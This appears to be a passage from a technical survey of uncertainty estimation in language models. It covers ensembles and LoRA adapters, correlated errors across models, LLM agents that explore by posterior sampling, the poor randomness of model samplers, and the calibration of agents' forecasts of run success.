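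Semantic entropy cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception from its training data. Its good results suggest that many errors by the tested models (7 to 70 billion parameters) were arbitrary rather than consistent.

### Varying the prompt

Rewording a question also changes a model's answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that measure this variation, most of which need only the model's text output. Because the weights stay fixed, a model that has learned the wrong capital of a country may well repeat it under every rewording. Rewording may also change the question's meaning slightly, so different answers can all be right.

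Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, school maths and programming. The two that performed best overall measure the similarity between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. Rankings changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering.

### Several adapters on one base model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its pretrained weights. For a weight matrix $W^*$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it learns a small correction,

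$$W=W^*+\alpha BA,$$

where $B$ is $d\times r$, $A$ is $r\times k$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With $d=k=5120$ and $r=8$, the correction has 81,920 parameters, compared with 26 million in the full matrix.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five LoRA adapters on LLaMA-13b, a model with 13 billion parameters. Each adapter took up 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so every member begins as the same model. They diverge because $A$ starts from random values and the training examples come in a different order. On the task where Wang and colleagues separated these two causes, the order of examples contributed more.

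The ensembles generally improved accuracy and calibration over a single adapter, but the gains shrank as the number of adapters rose to 20. The table gives results for ensembles of five on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. *Log loss* penalises giving the right answer a low probability, and the last column shows what a model would score by giving every option the same probability.

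| Questions | Training examples | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | Log loss of equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 8,741 | 83% | 0.06 | 0.58 | 1.61 |
| Elementary science | 4,957 | 85% | 0.07 | 0.58 | 1.39 |
| School science, easy | 2,249 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| School science, hard | 1,119 | 69% | 0.19 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Social sciences | 397 | 60% | 0.28 | 2.72 | 1.39 |
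| Science and maths | 411 | 41% | 0.40 | 4.04 | 1.39 |

On the last three tasks, the ensemble's probabilities were worse than no information, even though its answers were well above chance. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on the last task was about 81%. These tasks also had the least training data, so estimated epistemic uncertainty should have been highest there, though they were also harder. Strong weight decay, which pulls the matrix $B$ towards zero, prevented the surge in log loss, while ensembling alone did not.

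Wang and colleagues tested the ensemble's average prediction, but not whether greater disagreement between adapters indicates a more likely error. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) treats LoRA adapters for Mistral-7b as approximate posterior samples and tracks entropy measures during fine-tuning to compare how difficult different subjects are for the model.

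An ensemble of adapters that differ only in their random seed also misses the uncertainty that comes from variation in the fine-tuning data. In tests by Jain and Bates, this was the smaller part of the uncertainty. Training each adapter on its own resample of the data would capture that part with little extra computation, but it would not capture uncertainty about what the base model learned in pretraining.

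### How much diversity shared pretraining removes

To measure that loss, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that predict text one character at a time. Some runs were independent, and others split off from a shared run after a fraction $b/T$ of the training. They defined *spread* as the amount by which pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss below the members' average. The share of spread that a late split loses is roughly

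$$0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445}.$$

Splitting halfway through training loses 63% of the spread, and splitting with a tenth of the training left loses 82%. Pairs of adapters had only a quarter to a half of the spread of fully trained branches from the same checkpoint. That checkpoint came 62.5% of the way through training, so by this formula the adapters kept only about 8–15% of the spread of independent models. Larger adapters had more spread, but even very large ones had less than half that of full branches.

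A training penalty on similar predictions increased the spread among the ensemble's members but made each member worse, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the ensemble's loss. EDAC's diversity term worked better with robot critics, but it was designed to make their estimates more conservative rather than to improve the average prediction.

### Models from different developers

Models that several companies have already trained need no further training, and they can expose a confident mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the meaning of one model's answers with those of similar-sized models. Their epistemic score is

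$$\text{similarity among the model's own answers}-\text{similarity to the other models' answers}.$$

If a model gives the same answer every time, its self-similarity is 1. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, the epistemic score is 0.7, although sampling the first model repeatedly would show no uncertainty.

The experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, and compared two answers from each model with ten answers from one. Adding the epistemic score to the usual measure of self-consistency improved the ranking of errors. Among the 5% of answers with the most consistent samples, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones. The score worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

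However, these models are not draws from a posterior. A strong model may disagree with a weak one simply because the weak one is wrong, which is why Hamidieh and colleagues chose models of similar ability. Models may also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer and sharing a basic design each raised agreement by about 7 percentage points.

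Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that the models differ. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

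$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Adding many more models may not reveal a shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a set of about 12,000 that all 37 tested models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. At 100%, an ensemble of all 37 models would show no disagreement. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, but the models' agreement doesn't show which ones.

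Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula for correlated judges, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. Part of any such correlation is aleatoric, because two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will miss by the same amount in the same direction whatever happens. The human figures also come from other research, so the comparison is loose.

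### Does disagreement vanish in large models?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggested that disagreement between ensemble members may become useless as networks grow. Suppose each member of an ensemble is itself the average of $M$ networks whose predictions have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance between members is then $\sigma^2/M$, which approaches zero as $M$ grows even if the individual networks still disagree. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages many internal parts in the same way.

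In Kirsch's experiments, ensembles of wider networks disagreed less about both handwritten digits and unfamiliar images of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Even so, their disagreement distinguished the digits from the clothing slightly better. Kirsch also recovered much of the lost disagreement by extracting ten different subnetworks from one wide network. This is consistent with a wide network internally averaging the predictions of its subnetworks, but doesn't prove it. None of the experiments used language models.

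Later results are less uniform. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell as model size increased in one family of image models. In another family, they rose or stayed flat depending on the method. For a language model with adapters, the estimates did not change with the amount of fine-tuning data. Rosso and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data was so vast that the effect of more fine-tuning data was too small to see.

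Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that spread declined slowly as language models grew, in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size therefore cuts spread by 17–37%. They then split a member's average avoidable loss into the spread, which an ensemble can detect, and the loss that remains after pooling, which includes every error the members share. In one model family, a tenfold increase in size cut the spread by 31% and the remaining loss by 42%. If spread made up 20% of the avoidable loss before the increase, it would make up 23% afterward.

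This growing share depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly. It also seems to conflict with Kim's and Goel's finding that better models make more similar mistakes. Kim and Goel looked at wrong answers to exam questions, mostly by models from different developers, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged over ordinary text and mostly compared models that differed only in their seed. Larger models may resolve many small uncertainties about text and still share their mistakes on hard questions.

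In the larger public models, the ensemble's spread also predicted avoidable loss better than a single model's entropy did. This is direct evidence that training models separately adds information that a single model's distribution lacks. However, most of the ensembles predicted text less well than one larger model with the same total budget.

### Systems of several agents

When several language-model agents work on a task together, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct if they all run on the same model. It is even weaker if each agent reads the others' answers before writing its own, because an early mistake can then spread through the whole group.

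Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Every Response Counts*, estimate such a system's uncertainty by running it several times on the same task. Their method, MATU, converts the text of every step into a list of numbers and tries to reconstruct all the runs from a few common patterns. The uncertainty score is the reconstruction error, which is low when the runs follow similar reasoning. MATU therefore also detects runs that reach the same answer by different reasoning.

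The table gives the score's AUROC for detecting wrong final answers in a two-agent system. The second number in each cell is the AUROC of the best other method tested.

| Model behind the agents | Maths | Multi-step questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
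| GPT-4o | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.56 / 0.54 |

Outside mathematics, the score was barely better than guessing with GPT-4o. MATU repeats the whole conversation but keeps each agent's weights fixed, so, like semantic entropy, it gives a low uncertainty score to a system that makes the same mistake in the same way on every run.

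## A language-model agent that explores by posterior sampling

The ensembles in the previous section represent uncertainty as differences between models. A language model can also express uncertainty in words, by describing what past observations have established about an environment and what remains unknown. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) used such descriptions to run an existing algorithm, *posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (PSRL). Most language-model agents have past experience in their prompts but no explicit method of exploring. Arumugam and Griffiths instead used a separate language-model call for each step of PSRL, and none of their prompts tells the model to explore.

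### One hypothesis per episode

Malcolm Strens proposed PSRL in 2000. The agent starts with a prior belief about its environment $M$, meaning the rewards and next states that follow each action. In episode $k$, with the history $H_k$ of all earlier episodes, it takes four steps:

1. Draw one environment from the current belief, $M_k\sim P(M\mid H_k)$.
2. Find the policy $\pi_k$ that would earn the most if $M_k$ were the real environment.
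3. Follow $\pi_k$ for the whole episode and record what happens as $\tau_k$.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, $P(M\mid H_{k+1})\propto P(\tau_k\mid M)\,P(M\mid H_k)$.

The agent therefore follows each policy about as often as the probability it assigns to that policy being the best. It tries policies whose value is uncertain early on and drops them as evidence against them builds up. Keeping one hypothesis for a whole episode produces deep exploration, as following one value head does in bootstrapped DQN.

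The usual measure of success is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}\big).$$

An agent's regret levels off once it learns the best policy. If it stops improving before then, it loses the same amount in every episode and its regret grows linearly. Researchers have proved upper bounds on PSRL's average regret for environments with a modest number of states and actions.

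### Three kinds of call

Exact PSRL needs a probability distribution over all possible environments, which is impractical for most tasks described in language. Arumugam and Griffiths replaced the distribution with text describing what is known, what is uncertain and how uncertain it is.

One task is a combination lock with a code of three different digits. The agent enters one digit at a time and learns whether it is in the right place, elsewhere in the code or absent. There are 720 possible codes, and the agent has eight attempts. Suppose it first tries 123 and learns that 1 is in the right place, 2 is absent and 3 belongs elsewhere. The 3 must then come second, which leaves seven codes: 130, 134, 135, 136, 137, 138 and 139. The table shows how the second attempt might go.

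| Language-model call | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler, once per attempt | "The code starts with 1, 3. The last digit is 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, all equally likely." | "The code is 137." |
| Policy, once per digit | The hypothesis 137 and the latest feedback | 1, then 3, then 7 |
| Updater, once per attempt | The old belief and the feedback that 7 is absent | "The code starts with 1, 3. The last digit is 0, 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9, all equally likely." |

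With $K$ episodes of $H$ actions, the method needs $K(H+2)$ calls. Eight attempts at the lock take 40 calls, which cost about $0.11 with GPT-4o.

The wording of the initial belief affects what the updater records. When the initial belief gives each option's success rate as a Beta distribution, the updater keeps counts of successes and failures. For the lock, GPT-4o tended to list every remaining code, using more text than the other agents. In the word-guessing game Wordle, it recorded facts about letters and positions instead.

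### Results and failures

Arumugam and Griffiths compared their agent with three others. Reflexion has a language model write advice after each episode. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) puts all past episodes, or a random selection of them, into the prompt. In-context policy iteration uses language models to simulate the results of each action and picks the best action.

The PSRL agent had the lowest regret of the four on the lock and on a version of Wordle with six attempts. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved every agent in Wordle, but the best of the other agents with DeepSeek-R1 did not significantly outperform the PSRL agent with GPT-4o. Reflexion's early advice was often just to try untested letters, without a plan for doing so.

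A customer-service task showed how much the method depends on its initial belief. The agent had 20 turns to question a simulated customer and suggest fixes. GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes and sometimes left out the real one. Bayes' rule can't add the missing cause, because a probability of zero stays at zero. Even so, no other agent significantly outperformed PSRL. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list contained the real cause, PSRL did far better than the rest. The other agents' prompts contained no such list, so part of that lead may come from the extra information.

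The agent failed most clearly in RiverSwim, a chain of states with a current. Swimming upstream succeeds 35% of the time. The reward is 1 for reaching the far end and only 0.005 for swimming downstream at the start. On a chain of three states, the agent had nearly linear regret with GPT-4o. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, it matched exact PSRL, but each run cost $7.50 instead of $0.90. With a fourth state, its regret became linear again.

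Two of the three calls went wrong on the longer chain. The sampler gave noticeable probability to impossible moves with invented rewards, even after much contrary evidence. The policy model also planned badly when its hypothesis was close to the truth. On the shorter chain, the GPT-4o updater occasionally deleted a transition from the belief, which ended learning if the transition was on the route to the large reward.

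PSRL also has a limitation that better language models can't remove. It enters only codes that might be right, so in the lock example it tests one new digit per attempt and needs four attempts on average to try all the way to the answer. Entering 045 could not open the lock, but it would test three digits at once, and an agent that did this could always open the lock within three attempts. Arumugam and Griffiths built a second agent on *information-directed sampling*, which chooses action probabilities that minimise

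$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{expected information gain}}.$$

Language models estimate both quantities for each action, so choosing one digit takes 20 calls. This agent outperformed the PSRL agent on the lock.

### Is the hypothesis a real sample?

PSRL's guarantees assume that the first step is a random draw from the belief. Suppose option A has succeeded in three of four tries, and option B has failed in its only try. If every success rate was equally likely at first, A's rate now follows a Beta(4, 2) distribution, with mean 0.67, and B's follows Beta(1, 2), with mean 0.33. Random draws from these distributions rank B above A with probability 1/7. A language model that returned values close to the means would never try B again.

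Arumugam and Griffiths saw this happen on a problem with five options, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Their prompt told the sampler not to return the average, but at temperatures of 1 or below it still often favoured the option with the most successes so far. At 1.2, the agent explored more like exact Thompson sampling and had lower regret over 100 steps. The lower regret doesn't show that the agent sampled accurately, because greedy choices can do well over a short run, and there were only 20 runs.

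The lock hardly tests the sampler's randomness. All seven remaining codes are equally likely, so an agent that always entered the lowest one would do just as well on average. Success on the lock depends on choosing a hypothesis that fits the evidence.

Direct tests suggest that language models are poor samplers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked 11 models for numbers from 15 distributions, including a Beta distribution. Ten of the models failed on all 15 when sampled with 1,000 separate calls per distribution, which resembles how PSRL uses its sampler. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability. As that probability rose, the share of "1" answers jumped in a single step instead of rising gradually.

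Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same weakness in models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked Gemini models to inspect one of four servers with equal probability. An attacker who knew the models' pattern would succeed at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% against truly random choices. No temperature setting they tried fixed the problem. Post-training may make it worse. When asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, while its base version gave every digit between 5% and 14%.

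Developers can check a sampler by repeating the same call and comparing the results with the stated belief. With seven equally likely codes, 700 calls should return each code about 100 times. The chi-square statistic,

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(\text{observed}_i-\text{expected}_i)^2}{\text{expected}_i},$$

exceeds 12.6 only 5% of the time for a correct sampler. If the model returned 137 in 300 calls and split the rest evenly, the statistic would be about 467.

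A simple fix is to supply the random number from outside the model. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to convert it into a draw. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this correctly for random digits, and those with at least 8 billion also did it for a normal distribution. In the lock example, a random number of 0.64 gives $0.64\times7=4.48$, which selects the fifth of the seven codes, 137. Letting the model write its own sampling code is less reliable, because Gu and colleagues' sandbox restarted with the same random seed on each call.

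Developers need to check the updater separately, because sampling correctly from a wrong belief doesn't correct the belief. For the lock, a program can list every code that fits the feedback and compare this list with the updater's text. Few realistic tasks have an exact answer to compare with. But when the environment doesn't change, Bayes' rule gives the same belief whatever the order of the observations, so developers could give the updater the same observations in a different order and look for differences in the resulting belief.

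### Later ways to hold and sample a belief

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents the three-call design as a reusable template. Other work changes the belief or the sampler. *LAMB* (2026) argues that storing several hypotheses as text wastes space, because each one restates the evidence they share. When space is limited, an agent must forget findings or commit to one hypothesis too early. LAMB stores the hypotheses as learned vectors alongside one shared description, so each extra hypothesis adds only one token.

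*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) removes the updater's errors by using a hand-written program to maintain the belief and describe it to the language model. This setup can test whether access to a belief improves decisions, separately from whether a model can maintain one.

Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, fine-tune a language model instead of prompting it, so that its probability of producing a candidate approaches the probability that the candidate is the best. They also prove a regret bound for an idealised version of the method. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a looser version of posterior sampling to robots. It draws a differently worded instruction for each attempt, which changes the robot policy's behaviour. A vision-language model then revises the set of instructions based on the results.

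### Exploration without the algorithm

Newer models may explore well enough without this scaffolding. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three prompted models on problems with three options and fixed rewards. The table shows regret in a clothing-recommendation task, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB1 is a classical rule that picks the option with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

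| Agent | Random labels | Labels that rank options correctly | Labels with best and worst swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | – | – |

With random labels, two of the models did about as well as UCB1. With swapped labels, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the option called "Highest", although trying each option once would have revealed the best one. Gemini largely ignored the ranks, but its regret rose to 0.56 when misleading labels relied on general knowledge about clothing. Arumugam and Griffiths labelled their five options with random letters, so their test would not have detected this bias.

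Small models can fail even without misleading labels. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) found that Llama-3.1 8B chose the best option in only 10% of 500 steps at a temperature of 0.7. They argue that temperature varies the model's wording, but different wordings may describe the same action. Their method asks the model for a list of different actions and samples from it using the model's own probabilities, with less randomness over time. With this method, the model chose the best option 70% of the time, compared with 74% for exact Thompson sampling. Raising the temperature to 1.5 without the method gave 68%, though higher temperatures also produced more invalid actions. In the text game TextWorld, the method raised another small model's score from 31.4% to 45.5%.

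The strongest models have improved much faster. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal. The score for each level depends on the square of the ratio of human to AI actions, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%. In March 2026 every frontier model scored below 1% overall, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

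Those top scores required software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. When GPT-6 Astra could keep only the notes it chose, it scored 62.7%. Memory therefore made a large difference to the score, but neither setup included a posterior-sampling algorithm. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules and used them to plan and to track the game's state.

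These results are consistent with the sampling failures, because an agent can sometimes explore well without randomness. UCB1 uses no random draws, and an agent can solve many puzzles by working through the remaining explanations in any sensible order. Noisy rewards are a different test, because an agent must sometimes retry an option that failed through bad luck. The models in *Semantic Bandits* were much weaker than Astra, so Astra may not share their failures.

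## Estimating whether a language-model agent's run will succeed

An agent that samples hypotheses uses its uncertainty to decide what to try next, but the people who deploy an agent need to estimate the probability that its current run will succeed. A run is the sequence of actions from the user's request to the result. Suppose a user tells a booking agent, "Move my flight to Friday." The agent looks up the reservation, searches for flights, asks about the price and changes the booking. If it opens the wrong reservation at the start, the run fails even if every later step looks correct.

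### Where an agent's uncertainty comes from

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describe a run as alternating actions $A_i$ by the agent and observations $O_i$ from tools or the user. If entropy measures the uncertainty $U$, the total for a run of $T$ turns splits into

$$U(\text{run})=U(\text{request})+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[U(A_i\mid\text{history})+U(O_i\mid A_i,\text{history})\big].$$

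Methods designed for single answers usually measure only one term of this sum, the uncertainty of one action. The observation terms are hard to estimate because the agent's model does not produce the observations. Oh and colleagues used an agent's own probabilities to measure how surprising a simulated user's messages were, and the results differed markedly from those calculated with the model that wrote the messages. Estimates from a separate model, prompted to act as an observer, were often closer.

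*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five sources of uncertainty, each of which calls for a different response. The booking examples below are invented.

| Source | Booking example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Friday" could mean this week or next | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know the fee for changing a flight | Look it up |
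| Tools and surroundings | A search returns yesterday's price | Repeat or cross-check the search |
| Accumulated error | The agent opened the wrong reservation | Go back and replan |
| Other agents | A second agent repeats the first one's mistake | Check the claim and keep dissenting answers |

### Questions that change the kind of uncertainty

Uncertainty caused by an ambiguous request is hard to classify as either epistemic or aleatoric. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The uncertainty looks aleatoric because the conversation so far does not determine the answer, and more training would not change that. It also looks epistemic because the agent can ask which country the user means. When the agent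 stops asking, any remaining uncertainty becomes aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the labels mainly depend on which uncertainties someone intends to reduce.

They also argue that researchers disagree about the definitions even when no conversation is involved. Suppose a learner knows only that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. The entropy formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 1 bit, the maximum, while a definition that counts the remaining plausible models gives a value close to zero because only two are left.

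Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms are still useful in training, for example when developers choose which data to collect. In conversations, they want agents to notice missing information, ask about it and explain in words what they are still unsure of. A question works like the moisture sensor in the earlier robot example, except that the agent can choose when to use it. Their argument is therefore against giving each uncertainty a fixed label, but a designer still needs to know whether training, a search or a question would reduce it.

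Lin and colleagues describe in their survey a rule by which the agent chooses the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about what the user wants. Suppose eight flights are equally likely to suit the user, and four leave in the morning and four in the afternoon. Asking "morning or afternoon?" gains 1 bit of information, while asking about one particular flight gains only 0.54 bits. The agent asks only if the gain is worth the trouble it causes the user.

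### Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time

Calibrated probabilities for each step don't determine the probability that the whole run succeeds, which also depends on how errors at different steps are related. Suppose a run needs ten correct steps, and the agent correctly gives each step a 95% chance of success. If errors are independent, all ten steps succeed in $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$ of runs. If all the errors occur in the same 5% of runs, the success rate is 95%. If no run contains more than one error, the ten 5% failure rates add up and only 50% of runs succeed.

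The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t,$$

where $R$ is the run's chance of success and $q_t$ is the probability that step $t$ succeeds when all earlier steps have succeeded. When errors always occur together, $q_1=0.95$ and every later $q_t$ is 1, which gives 95%.

Multiplying an agent's stated step confidences also gives the wrong result when the agent is overconfident. If an agent states 95% for steps that succeed 90% of the time, the product for ten independent steps is 60%, but the true chance of success is 35%. Errors that tend to occur together have the opposite effect and make the product too low. Lin and colleagues tested the product on chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. Almost all of the increase came from overconfidence, because errors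 have little opportunity to spread between unrelated questions.

The product also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, but agents can retry a search or undo a change. A designer could instead count a step as successful if the run can still succeed afterwards. The product of conditional probabilities would then be exact, but nobody can observe that kind of success during the run.

### Calibration at checkpoints

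Lin and colleagues avoid the need for step labels by comparing forecasts with the run's final outcome. At several *checkpoints* along a run, the agent or a monitor forecasts the probability that the whole run will succeed. They sort all $n$ forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%, and compute

$$\text{checkpoint calibration error}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate}_m-\text{average forecast}_m\big|,$$

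where $n_m$ is the number of forecasts in bin $m$.

Pooling checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 70% chance of success, but the success rate is 80% at early checkpoints and 60% at an equal number of late ones. The pooled success rate is 70%, so the calibration error is zero even though every forecast is off by 10 points. To detect this, Lin and colleagues also report the *signed gap*, the average forecast minus the success rate, for each stage of the run. Here it is −0.10 early and +0.10 late.

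### Stated confidence against the step number

The experiments tested four models on real runs. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, where an agent has to combine facts from several articles. The agent could search or give its final answer, with a limit of six steps. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B completed 416, each with a limit of 50 steps. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and its estimate of the probability that the whole run would succeed.

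The baseline was a simple statistical model that predicted success from the step number alone. Singh used a step counter for a similar purpose when auditing the quadruped's simulator. In the table, a positive gap means overconfidence, and random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
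| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | −0.096 | +0.286 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 71.7% | +0.245 | +0.608 | Above 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51.4% | −0.117 | +0.420 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 31.7% | +0.301 | +0.832 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

Stated confidence ranked runs clearly better than the step number only for Gemini, and the gap late in Gemini's runs is based on only 13 checkpoints. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the household tasks, the step number was much better. Llama's stated confidence was worse than guessing, so a monitor using it would have tended to favour runs that later failed.

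The step number predicts success well in ALFWorld because successful runs end early, while failing ones continue until the limit. Runs on the easiest task type averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while those on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. An agent still working at step 45 is probably failing. This also explains part of the late overconfidence. As successful runs end, the remaining runs are less likely to succeed, so an agent whose forecast stays the same becomes more overconfident.

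Qwen2.5-32B had a calibration error of 0.125 when forecasts from all steps were pooled, but the gap at individual steps rose from −0.166 at the first to +0.320 at the sixth. Recalibrating all its forecasts together cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the gaps at late steps almost unchanged. For Llama, recalibration cut the pooled error from 0.650 to below 0.001 by giving nearly every checkpoint the same forecast. The recalibrated forecasts had an AUROC of 0.498, which is about chance level.

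The run's final length is an even stronger clue, but a live monitor can't use it because it isn't known until the run ends. On HotpotQA, 77% of Qwen2.5-32B's three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Adding the final length to the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. Scores that researchers compute after a run ends may benefit from the same length information.

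### How household runs fail

ALFWorld includes a planner that can compute how many steps are still needed from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not increase this number. Qwen's first 20 steps were all correct in 62% of runs, while multiplying the success rates of the separate steps gives 49%. Errors thus tended to occur in the same runs, so the product underestimated the chance of 20 correct steps.

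In runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models' average confidence in the mistaken action was about 85%. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the error's effects, so a warning has to come early to be useful.

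The step confidences can't simply replace the forecasts for the whole run. Both models were underconfident about their steps throughout, increasingly so towards the end, while their forecasts for the run became too high.

The long runs used only models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Gemini did only the short task. The results so far show that stated confidence should be tested against the step number in each new setting, but they do not show that it fails in today's best agents.

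### Customer-service conversations

Oh and colleagues tested larger models on τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer and can change records in a database. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 each attempted 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks once. Oh and colleagues averaged three measures over each run: how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions, the entropy of its word choices, and its stated confidence.

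The AUROC for predicting the outcome ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and was highest for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom tasks. Kimi succeeded on 96.5% of its telecom tasks, so its AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 on them depend on only four failures.

Averaging also treats every kind of action alike. An agent that reasons its way to a confident guess about what a customer wants can have lower average uncertainty than one that asks and then acts on the answer, and still be more likely to fail. In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed runs than in successful ones.

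Oh and colleagues suggest that when an agent asks a question or looks something up, the information it gains about the request should be subtracted from its uncertainty. Other actions would add uncertainty as before. This is a proposal for building an estimator, and its main quantity, the information gained from a message, is hard to estimate.

### Passing uncertainty from step to step

Other methods try to track how uncertainty at an early step affects the later steps that depend on it. The simplest give some steps more weight than others. SAUP learns weights that depend on the agent's situation, while *TRACER* (2026) scores each step by the highest of four warning signs: improbable wording, repetition, a mismatch with a tool's result and a misunderstanding with the user. It then scores the run mainly by its worst steps. Averaging over a run can hide short periods of trouble, which was also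 a problem for the robot policies in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*.

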